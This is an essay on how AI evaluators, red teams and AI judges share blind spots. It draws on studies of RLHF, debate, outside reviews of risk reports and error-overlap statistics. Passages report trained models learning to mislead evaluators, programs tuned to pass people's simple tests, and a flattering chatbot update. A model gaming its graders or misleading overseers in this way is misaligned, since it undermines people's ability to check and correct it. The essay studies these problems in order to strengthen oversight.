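Suppose one of the nine reviewers uses a new method, such as trying to complete a real task with the chatbot instead of reading its answers. This reviewer also misses 30 per cent of flaws, including 95 per cent of a different hard fifth. The share of flaws that all nine reviewers miss then falls from 12.6 per cent to 1.8 per cent. A panel that used only the original method would need 47 members to do as well.

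The benefit is smaller if the methods share weaknesses. If half of the flaws that are hard to find with the original method are also hard to find with the new one, the panel misses 7.2 per cent. If the same flaws are hard to find with both methods, the change has no benefit.

Even a fairly poor reviewer can help. Suppose the newcomer misses 60 per cent of every kind of flaw, twice as many as the others miss overall. The panel will miss about 8 per cent, because the newcomer still finds 40 per cent of the hard flaws. A reviewer who misses a flaw doesn't stop anyone else from finding it, whereas someone who scores answers badly can drag down an average. The harm comes from false alarms, which take time to check and may lead the company to stop listening.

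Littlewood and Miller also found that the best way to mix methods depends on how a system combines its programs. Some systems work as long as any one program works, which resembles a search. For certain systems of this kind, they could calculate how to divide the methods among the programs. They found no similarly simple rule for a majority vote of three.

They described a method as a series of decisions and showed that different decisions are likely to lead to different failures. A company could apply this to red-teaming by varying the language people test in, the users they imagine and the tasks they start with, which is easier than arranging a mixture of personalities.

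There is some evidence that a team of people can review better when its existing members are given different jobs. In the 1990s, Victor Basili and his colleagues had software developers at NASA check requirements documents from assigned points of view, such as a tester's or a user's. Teams that divided the work this way covered the documents better than teams that used their usual technique.

Studies of usability inspectors, who look for features of a product that will confuse its users, seem to suggest that people miss different things even without such help. Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen compared 11 studies in 2001. On average, two inspectors both found between 5 and 65 per cent of the problems that at least one of them found, depending on the study. This is a good reason to use more than one inspector. But these figures leave out the problems that neither inspector found, so they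 can't show whether every inspector overlooks, for example, the difficulties of people with poor eyesight.

### Who red-teams AI, and where they look

Early red-teaming relied heavily on crowdworkers. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described one of the first large exercises, in which 324 Americans made 38,961 attempts to get chatbots to misbehave. About 50 of them, roughly a sixth of the group, made about four-fifths of the attempts, so most of the search for failures depended on their habits and interests.

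The instructions people receive also limit what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, including 38 that relied on people. Some instructions asked testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single area of risk. The exercises also differed in whether they defined harm, how long they lasted (from thirty minutes to two weeks) and whether they used laypeople or licensed professionals.

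Feffer and colleagues conclude that the organisers effectively decide which harms an exercise can find. Nine people with very different backgrounds will all miss dangerous medical advice if the organisers tell them to look only for cybersecurity risks. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every flaw outside the instructions becomes hard to find. Broad instructions avoid this but may give people too little guidance to search any area well.

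Some companies and researchers say they did red-teaming but don't publish the instructions. Readers can't tell whether the team looked for a kind of harm and found none, or never looked. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least their main features, along with the results.

#### Matching testers to the people at risk

In 2024, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to improve both coverage and judgment with a method called STAR. They gave red-teamers specific instructions generated from a list of risks, so that the team would cover the list more evenly. They also matched people to the groups that a conversation might harm, and asked other people to settle disagreements instead of treating them as noise.

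Matching seems to affect people's judgments. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites a finding that members of a stereotyped group rated conversations involving that stereotype as more harmful than other people did. They may have recognised insults that outsiders missed, or they may have noticed the same insults and judged them more severely, as some groups of raters did when scoring the safety of conversations. Only recognising more insults would help a search for failures, so a researcher would need to record what people noticed as well as how harmful they thought it was.

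The same paper warns that red-teaming can be hard on the people who do it. They have to provoke harmful content as well as assess it, and some feel that they are being tested themselves. Asking people to spend hours getting a chatbot to insult their own group may therefore do them some harm. A company could reduce the burden by having others provoke the responses while members of the group help choose what to look for.

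In many companies, people outside the core team have little say in that choice. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) explains that developers often prioritise technical reproducibility, while policy staff worry about regulations and the company's reputation. Harms that people recognise from their own experience, such as coded hate speech or misgendering, are rarely formally included in the process. Red-teaming frameworks also lack clear ways to include people who know about them.

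Red-teamers come from a variety of jobs. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red-teaming in China, including company employees, outsourced workers, engineers, product managers and academics. But only one was a specialist in risk and crisis management, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Newcomers might bring fresh ideas, or they might all start with the same well-known examples.

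These studies give good reasons to care about the make-up of a red team, but they don't measure how much it matters. To measure that, researchers could give several teams a system with known flaws and count the flaws that everyone on each team missed. The teams would need the same instructions and amount of time, or a more varied team might do better for some other reason.

### Do safety reviewers think alike?

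Critics say the people who check AI companies' safety claims come from too small a circle. Much of the criticism concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and has funded a large share of research on catastrophic risks from AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some outside evaluators had come under attack for their close ties to the movement. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, described doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

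The most detailed of these criticisms concerns the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations that evaluate AI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that the same people appear on the boards and staff lists of different organisations. For example, one METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, had been a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. The chief executive of a third, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI, a philanthropic adviser and a university research centre, and had co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute.

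According to Bak-Coleman, many of the organisations grew with money from effective altruists, with exceptions such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. If a funder supports organisations whose view of AI it finds convincing, those organisations may share assumptions even if they never discuss their work with each other.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) firmly argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shared a research centre with people from AI laboratories. Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to monitor a company with thousands, and that it relies on free access to companies' models even though it refuses their money.

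These are mainly arguments about conflicts of interest, which may lead a reviewer to keep quiet about a flaw they have noticed. Rules about money and employment can reduce that problem without helping reviewers who share a blind spot notice the flaws they miss.

The critics show that people in the field have overlapping careers, funders and offices, but not that they miss the same flaws or that reviewers from outside the field would find more. Few people know how advanced AI systems work, so their careers would overlap even if they disagreed about a great deal.

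#### The evaluators' reply

The evaluators accept part of the criticism. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. It also asks companies to bring in several organisations with "differing viewpoints and areas of expertise" and to let evaluators explain where they disagree with each other and with company staff.

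The request for differing viewpoints addresses shared blind spots more directly than the rules about money do. Publishing disagreements would also help, since a single joint conclusion could leave out a failure that only one reviewer found. But if the organisations all recruit from the same network, five of them may find few failures that two would miss.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the employment rules in the forum's separate standard on independence miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard is too lenient about evaluators' families, friends and colleagues. He also points out that evaluators may soften their findings so that the company invites them back. Closing these gaps would make evaluators freer to report what they find, but would not necessarily change which failures they notice.

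### What METR added to Anthropic's review

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public record of what a second organisation can add. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger that the company's models might act against people's interests in high-stakes settings, and judged the risk of catastrophic harm to be low. Anthropic listed several limitations, including that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believed. It also included a review by Claude, its own AI.

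METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

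The difference in reasoning matters because good safeguards might still work on the next model, but a limit on what models can do will disappear as they improve. Someone who read only the two conclusions would have thought that METR had simply confirmed Anthropic's.

However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in its reasoning more easily than dangers it had left out. They also said they were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It removed nothing, and METR says the company's comments changed none of the review's conclusions.

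#### Other reviews

METR has also caught at least one plain mistake. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

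METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests of the AI model, suggested that the AI could not do research in important fields without help. Those tests used a different method from a staff survey, which is the kind of variety that helps in Littlewood and Miller's model.

METR later disagreed with Anthropic when it had access to much more private information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The extra access may have contributed to this disagreement, though the two 2026 reviews of automated research also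 covered different models.

An earlier pair of reviews shows why it is difficult to measure what each organisation contributed. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with one review by the company's own staff and another by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version and 3 significant and 9 minor ones in the final version. Anthropic had addressed many of the original problems between the two versions, so the review improved the report.

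But METR had received a draft of the internal review to inform its own review. If both reviews raised the same issue, METR might have found it independently or read about it in the draft. To find out how much a second organisation adds, a company would have to keep each review's findings from the other reviewers until both reviews were complete.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four of these reviews, but they could have agreed because both were right or because both overlooked the same danger. METR's criticisms are better evidence of its value than its agreement, because they show that it found problems Anthropic had missed or judged less serious.

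#### Closer access

METR's position has since changed. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The company also provided equipment and office space, and it cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

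METR can now look for dangers that Anthropic's reports leave out. But if its staff use the company's tools and talk to its employees every day, they may start to look in the same places Anthropic does. METR could guard against this by having some reviewers plan their search before they see the company's assessment, and by including others who never work in Anthropic's offices.

OpenAI has spread its outside review across more organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, although the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that its chief executive had promised. The four include METR, Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside them. If METR overlooks a kind of failure at Anthropic, it may also overlook it at OpenAI,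 but an assessor with a different method may have a chance to find it there.

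## What happens when an AI is trained or tested against a shared weakness?

Training an AI on a panel's scores, or using those scores to pick its best answer, makes a shared weakness more harmful than an ordinary test would suggest. An ordinary test measures how often evaluators misjudge typical answers. Training and selection favour the highest-scoring answers, which may score well because they are good or because the evaluators overrate them. If all the evaluators overrate the same answers, the winner may be the answer they overrate most.

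### The best of 100 answers

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers to the same request. Nine judges score them all, and the company keeps the answer with the highest average score. The answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and so does each judge's error. The judges are neither generous nor harsh overall.

The winning score will still tend to be too high, by an amount that depends on *r*, the correlation between the judges' errors:

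1. The variance of the panel's average error is V = r + (1 − r) / 9. This is 0.11 if the errors are independent and 0.73 if they have a correlation of 0.7.
2. Quality and error are unrelated, so the variance of the average scores is 1 + V. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which makes the winning score 2.51 × √(1 + V).
3. Error accounts for V / (1 + V) of the variance in the scores, and on average for the same share of the winning score. The overstatement is therefore 2.51 × V / √(1 + V).

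| | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning score | 2.64 | 3.30 |
| True quality of the winner | 2.38 | 1.90 |
| Overstatement | 0.26 | 1.40 |

The panel with shared errors picks a worse answer than the other panel does and gives it a higher score, so a company that compared the panels by the scores of their winning answers would prefer the wrong one.

Testing the judges on typical answers might not reveal the problem. If someone checked either panel on 100 random answers, the scores that were too high would roughly balance the ones that were too low. But the errors no longer balance once the company uses the scores to choose answers.

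If the judges' errors are correlated at 0.7, even an unlimited number of judges would reduce the overstatement only from 1.40 to 1.35. Generating 10,000 answers instead of 100 raises the overstatement to 2.15 for the panel with shared errors and 0.41 for the independent panel.

The top-scoring AI model is often the one its judges most overrated, just as the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. This is known as the winner's curse. Arbuzov applies the idea to a leaderboard of 20 equally good models. If each model succeeds half the time, a single judge with typical biases and noise would make the winner appear to succeed about 89 per cent of the time. Ten judges with unrelated biases would reduce this to 66 per cent, but ten judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 would reduce it only to 74 per cent, and adding more judges like these would never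 bring it below 71 per cent. Arbuzov assumed the sizes of the biases and noise rather than measuring them.

A panel that overrates every answer by the same amount still picks the same winner, so only errors that raise some answers above others do harm. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that such errors inflate the winner's score only slowly as the number of answers grows, if extreme errors are no more common than in a bell curve. But the proof does not cover training in which the AI keeps adapting to its judges, because the judges may make larger errors on the new kinds of answers it learns to write.

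The same paper tested the benefit of averaging on maths problems. A small language model made 32 attempts at each of 120 problems, and AI judges picked one attempt per problem. Using their average score, a panel of five judges picked a correct attempt for 10 per cent of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than a typical single judge. The panel also overstated the quality of its choices less. But about 37 per cent of the problems had at least one correct attempt, so the panel usually missed a correct attempt when there was one.

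### Assertive answers

An early experiment found that people trust confident writing too much. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told chatbots to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Complex language did not affect their reports of factual errors in this way.

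Another group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, and a third group rated how assertive the answers seemed. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Assertive answers may sometimes have been better, so the correlation alone does not show a bias. But training a chatbot to get high ratings for quality will probably make it more assertive, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

### Training that made mistakes more convincing

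Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how such training affects the people who check the answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's ratings. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators judged 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after it, without knowing which were which.

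Training made the evaluators approve more outputs, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often they approved wrong ones:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story | Arguments like those that had convinced earlier evaluators | 41% | 65% |
| Questions about a story | Answers like those that chatbot users prefer | 47% | 70% |
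| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

Wen and colleagues screened the people who judged the story questions, but between 71 and 76 per cent of those they kept still made more mistakes on the trained model's answers. They started with 45 people, had them practise on ten arguments, and removed those who were very inaccurate, especially if they agreed with whatever the AI argued. Most of the 35 who remained were teachers, writers, editors or college students. The experiment did not include less articulate people for comparison.

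The programming task shows how a habit common among evaluators can give them a shared blind spot. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded the AI for passing two simple tests. Passing those tests had a correlation of 0.59 with an evaluator's verdict, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts.

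After training, the AI's programs were harder to read and better at passing the tests that people tend to write. One program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the full set, but the evaluator noticed the fault at once. Nine of the ten evaluators did worse on the trained model's programs. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain the extra mistakes.

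#### A challenge to the result

The training may have been unrealistic. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories off so early that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not see the stories at all. Because the AI could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not check its answers, training could reward only answers that sounded right.

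Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two story setups, using a newer model and the full stories, among other changes. The AI's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, its accuracy stayed near the 50 per cent expected by chance. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. They also found milder problems with the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

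The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading answers as often as the original experiment suggested, but it doesn't change the finding that the trained models' mistakes fooled more evaluators. Together, the two studies suggest that models learn to persuade when convincing wrong answers earn the same reward as right ones. A panel of evaluators with a shared blind spot creates this problem for whatever they all overlook, even if they judge everything else well.

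Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback can reward an AI for misleading people, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' ratings. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is a likely example, although flattery is easier to notice than a subtle error in a program.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

The evaluators in the story task had only three minutes for each answer, and more time might have helped them. But in a study by Recchia and colleagues, time and internet access were not enough. They recruited 106 British freelancers and gave each 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants said how likely each of two possible answers was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

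GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They each did roughly 16 hours of research and answered 73 to 74 per cent of the questions correctly, no better than if they had accepted everything GPT-4 wrote.

Researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. For example, one participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that GPT-4 must be right. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that fits what one already believes. Participants' confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong, so the research was of some use.

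Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but these did not improve accuracy. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, subject experts thought only 39 per cent of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants with medical, legal or invented-language experience did not do clearly better than the rest, although qualified lawyers or surgeons might have.

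The experiment shows another way that people working separately can make the same mistake. If 106 people all read the same wrong answer before starting their research, they will tend to look for evidence in the same direction. Choosing evaluators from different backgrounds might not make their errors independent if the company shows them all the AI's answer first.

#### Attitudes to AI

People differ in how readily they accept an AI's suggestions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The participants' attitudes to AI and automation, surveyed a week earlier, predicted their performance better than demographics did. Sceptics found errors more reliably, while people who liked automation accepted too many wrong suggestions.

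Companies should therefore be careful not to hire only AI enthusiasts as evaluators. Enthusiasts are probably more likely to apply, and an interviewer at an AI company may like them. A panel of enthusiasts could vary in education, age and nationality and still all tend to trust the AI too much.

Task design can also bias a whole panel in the same direction. When participants had to supply the correct figure for every error they flagged, they accepted more of the wrong suggestions. Paying them for accuracy had no consistent effect. If a company requires evaluators to justify each objection in writing, but not each approval, they may all object less often.

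### Does debate expose the errors?

The freelancers had nobody to argue against GPT-4. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to point out what is wrong with an answer, so the judge only has to recognise the error, not find it. In one of the first tests, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people answer hard questions about stories after reading one or two rounds of arguments for opposing answers. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy. The judges could also skim the story for 90 seconds, and they may have learned more from that than from the arguments.

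Longer debates worked better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used similar questions but did not let the judges see the story. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers and could quote short passages. The judge could ask questions and choose when to end the debate. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

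| Who argued | Judges' accuracy after a debate | Judges' accuracy after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 there was no clear difference. GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers, and judges caught it more often than they caught human advisers. Human advisers deceived judges in 40 per cent of the consultancies where they argued for the wrong answer.

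Skill in argument seems to help the judge when an equally skilled opponent can reply, and to mislead the judge when nobody can. Consistent with this, judges were more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters, but less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants, although either difference could be due to chance. A company that hires articulate reviewers could apply this by assigning one of them to argue against each release. If managers cannot check the evidence and hear it only from one eloquent reviewer, they are in the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

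#### Who judged

The debate experiment cannot show whether articulate people make better judges, because nearly everyone in it was articulate. The same 19 people served as debaters and judges. Twelve were on New York University's debate team, six were on the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument.

The judges differed in accuracy. The best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and every judge in the better half was right at least 90 per cent of the time. Some of the difference may be luck, since a judge with an 84 per cent chance of being right each time would get 18 debates in a row right about 4 per cent of the time. The researchers did not test whether the best judges would stay the best on new debates or whether they had anything else in common, so the results are little help in deciding whom to hire.

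#### Recognising an error

Debate can work only if the judge recognises an error once a debater has exposed it. Michael and colleagues studied why judges made mistakes in human debates, and some mistakes had more than one cause. In 38 per cent of the mistakes, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29 per cent, the dishonest debater had appealed to the judge's false intuition. In 25 per cent, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Rhetoric and style misled the judge in only 8 per cent.

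The honest debaters made mistakes too, failing to use important evidence in 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong. Better debaters might have used it, but they cannot fully make up for a judge who does not understand the point. In the rare disease example, an opponent might explain that healthy people with false positive results greatly outnumber those who are ill. A judge who can follow the arithmetic will reject the chatbot's answer of 99 per cent, but one who believes that a positive result from a 99 per cent accurate test must be right 99 per cent of the time may think the opponent is confusing the issue.

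If every judge on a panel has that intuition, the whole panel may fall below the level of ability that Irving and Askell thought debate might need. Michael and colleagues' experiment did not test how debate works on people who start with the same wrong belief, because its judges had no strong opinions about the stories beforehand.

#### Later debates

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates between AIs on similar questions. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had no arguments to read. AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without arguments. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. This is the best support for the hope that true arguments have an advantage when both sides argue well.

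But an adviser who lies half the time is easier to outperform than a real chatbot that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using debate or a similar method did better than people who were just given a leading AI's best answer. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, they tried adding short AI-written arguments for both sides. People who could only question a chatbot were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who also saw the arguments and 75 per cent for the chatbot alone. However, one round of arguments is a weak form of debate, and longer debates might have worked better.

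### AI judges

Companies increasingly use AI models as judges. These models are articulate because their developers trained them to write text that people rate highly, but they also share many errors. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time.

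*Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models* (Madhyastha, 2025) reports that Kim and colleagues found more shared error among models from the same company and among more accurate models. AI judges also gave too much credit to models that made the same mistakes as the judges. Shashwat Goel and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Better AI judges will make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder for another AI to catch.

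A company can reduce the problem by choosing judges that fail on different items. When Madhyastha compared 17 models, the overlap in their errors varied a lot between pairs and between tasks. A pair that works well for checking maths may therefore work poorly for checking whether a chatbot followed instructions. For some tasks, ordinary software can do part of the checking, such as counting the words in an answer or comparing a number with the correct one, and the quality of the writing doesn't affect the result.

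Human reviewers may not catch what AI judges miss, because training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people overlook. AISI researchers made this argument in 2026 and added that AIs may also make mistakes no person would make, which reviewers would not think to look for.

The danger grows when a company combines many pieces of AI-written research. Ten studies might each conclude that a new model is safe, and each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same assumption, which has a 20 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20 per cent. Reviewers who also accept the assumption could read every study carefully and approve them all.

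## How can a shared blind spot be found, and a better panel chosen?

A company can find a shared blind spot by giving its evaluators items with known answers and counting how often they get the same ones wrong. It can then choose new evaluators partly by whether they correctly judge items the others get wrong. No one seems to have published such a count for human evaluators hired in different ways, so the best examples come from AI judges, image recognition and forecasting.

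### Why agreement can't reveal shared errors

Labelling projects often measure quality with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The formula doesn't account for which ratings are correct. If 30 of 100 answers are flawed, alpha is 1 for a panel that unanimously flags only those 30, and also for a panel that unanimously flags 30 good answers and passes all the flawed ones.

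In practice, alpha can reveal little about a panel's accuracy. For Kohli's nine AI judges, alpha was nearly the same on three sets of questions (0.55, 0.55 and 0.58), but the majority verdict was right 72, 78 and 89 per cent of the time. Several people who manage labelling projects told Harvey and colleagues that high agreement doesn't imply correct labels, but they pursued it because outsiders expected it before accepting the data.

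Collecting more ratings doesn't help either. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if raters' errors can depend on each other in any way, their verdicts alone give no information about how many items are flawed. If a panel flags 20 per cent of answers, the true figure could be anything from none to all of them. The range stays that wide even if flawed answers get at least as many flags as good ones. The paper is about AI raters, but the proof applies to any kind of rater.

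Testing the panel on answers already known to be good or flawed narrows the range of possible flaw rates in a new batch. Suppose the test shows that the panel flags at least 80 per cent of flawed answers and at most 10 per cent of good ones. If it then flags 20 per cent of a new batch, the flawed share is at most 0.20 / 0.80 = 25 per cent and at least (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 11 per cent. These bounds hold only if the panel does as well on the new batch as it did on the test.

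### Counting shared mistakes

A company could measure shared error in four steps:

1. Mix known-answer items into evaluators' ordinary work without marking them.
2. Record each evaluator's verdicts before anyone discusses them, and mark each one right or wrong.
3. For each pair of evaluators, count the items both got wrong and compare this with the number expected if their errors were independent.
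4. List the items that most of the panel missed and look for what they have in common.

Suppose two evaluators, A and B, each judge the same 1,000 items and get 250 wrong:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 650 | 100 | 750 |
| A wrong | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Two evaluators are each wrong on 25% of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 items, but both are wrong on 150.

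Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this comparison into a single number called error consistency. It is the share of items on which both evaluators are right or both are wrong, corrected for chance:

observed = (650 + 150) / 1,000 = 0.80

expected = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

error consistency = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.47

A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the evaluators are right and wrong on exactly the same items. For two equally accurate evaluators, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret the value as the share of items one would have to copy from the other, judging the rest independently, to produce the same overlap. For A and B, that share is 47 per cent. With equal accuracy, the value is also the correlation between their errors, so A and B together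 are worth 2 / 1.47, or about 1.4, independent evaluators.

Error consistency can be misleadingly low when one evaluator is much more accurate than the other. If evaluator A is wrong on 5 per cent of items and evaluator B on 25 per cent, their error consistency cannot exceed 0.27, even if B repeats every mistake A makes. A company should therefore also count the items that both evaluators get wrong.

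AI judges' errors overlap partly because some items are hard for everyone. To account for this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which human annotators disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06 after the shuffling, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained little of the overlap.

A company that suspects its own selection filter could compare the error overlap within pairs of evaluators who both got in through an essay with the overlap within pairs where one got in another way. If the overlap is 0.47 for both kinds of pair, the essay is probably not the cause. If it is 0.47 for the first kind and 0.20 for the second, at similar levels of accuracy, the company has good evidence that the essay selects people who make the same mistakes.

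An average over the whole panel can hide a shared blind spot. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that when errors are concentrated in one group of AI judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority verdict becomes less reliable. Five judges who share a blind spot can outvote the other four on a panel of nine, so a company should check the correlation between every pair of judges.

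The most informative items for finding a shared blind spot are the ones that every judge got wrong. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. In about half of the mistakes on those items, a judge saw a contradiction between two sentences that didn't contradict each other. A company that found such a pattern among its evaluators could warn them about it or add an evaluator that doesn't tend to make that mistake.

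#### How many items are enough?

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items per judge, hard enough that judges get about 75 per cent right, and no more than 90 per cent, because judges who make few mistakes provide little evidence about which mistakes they share. With 400 items, the 95 per cent confidence interval for error consistency is still about 0.2 wide. A company can calculate the interval by repeatedly drawing a new set of items at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and measuring how much error consistency varies between sets.

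At five minutes each, 1,000 items would take an evaluator 83 hours and cost about $4,600 at the rates Mercor advertised for generalists. An average over a whole panel needs fewer items than an estimate for one pair of evaluators, because it draws on many pairs. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of judges stabilized after about 200 items.

A test for a particular blind spot needs enough examples of that kind of error. A panel that catches all 30 wrong dosages a company has planted could still miss nearly 10 per cent of wrong dosages in general, because a panel with that miss rate would catch all 30 about 4 per cent of the time.

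#### Who writes the answers?

A company can make known-answer items by inserting errors into good work. Tyser, Segev and colleagues did this with research papers in *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024), comparing AI-written reviews of each paper before and after they added the errors. The same design would work for people if each evaluator saw only one version. Since the versions are equally fluent, comparing their scores would show whether evaluators noticed the error.

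However, people can insert only the errors they think of. If the company's staff share the panel's blind spot, they won't plant the flaws that would reveal it, and may even put wrong answers in the key. Suppose the key repeats A and B's mistake on 60 of the 150 items they both got wrong. Their accuracy will appear to be 81 per cent instead of 75, and their error consistency 0.35 instead of 0.47.

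Random mistakes in the answer key do much less damage. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately reversed between 1 and 10 per cent of the correct answers, the average correlation between judges' errors rose only from 0.21 to 0.23.

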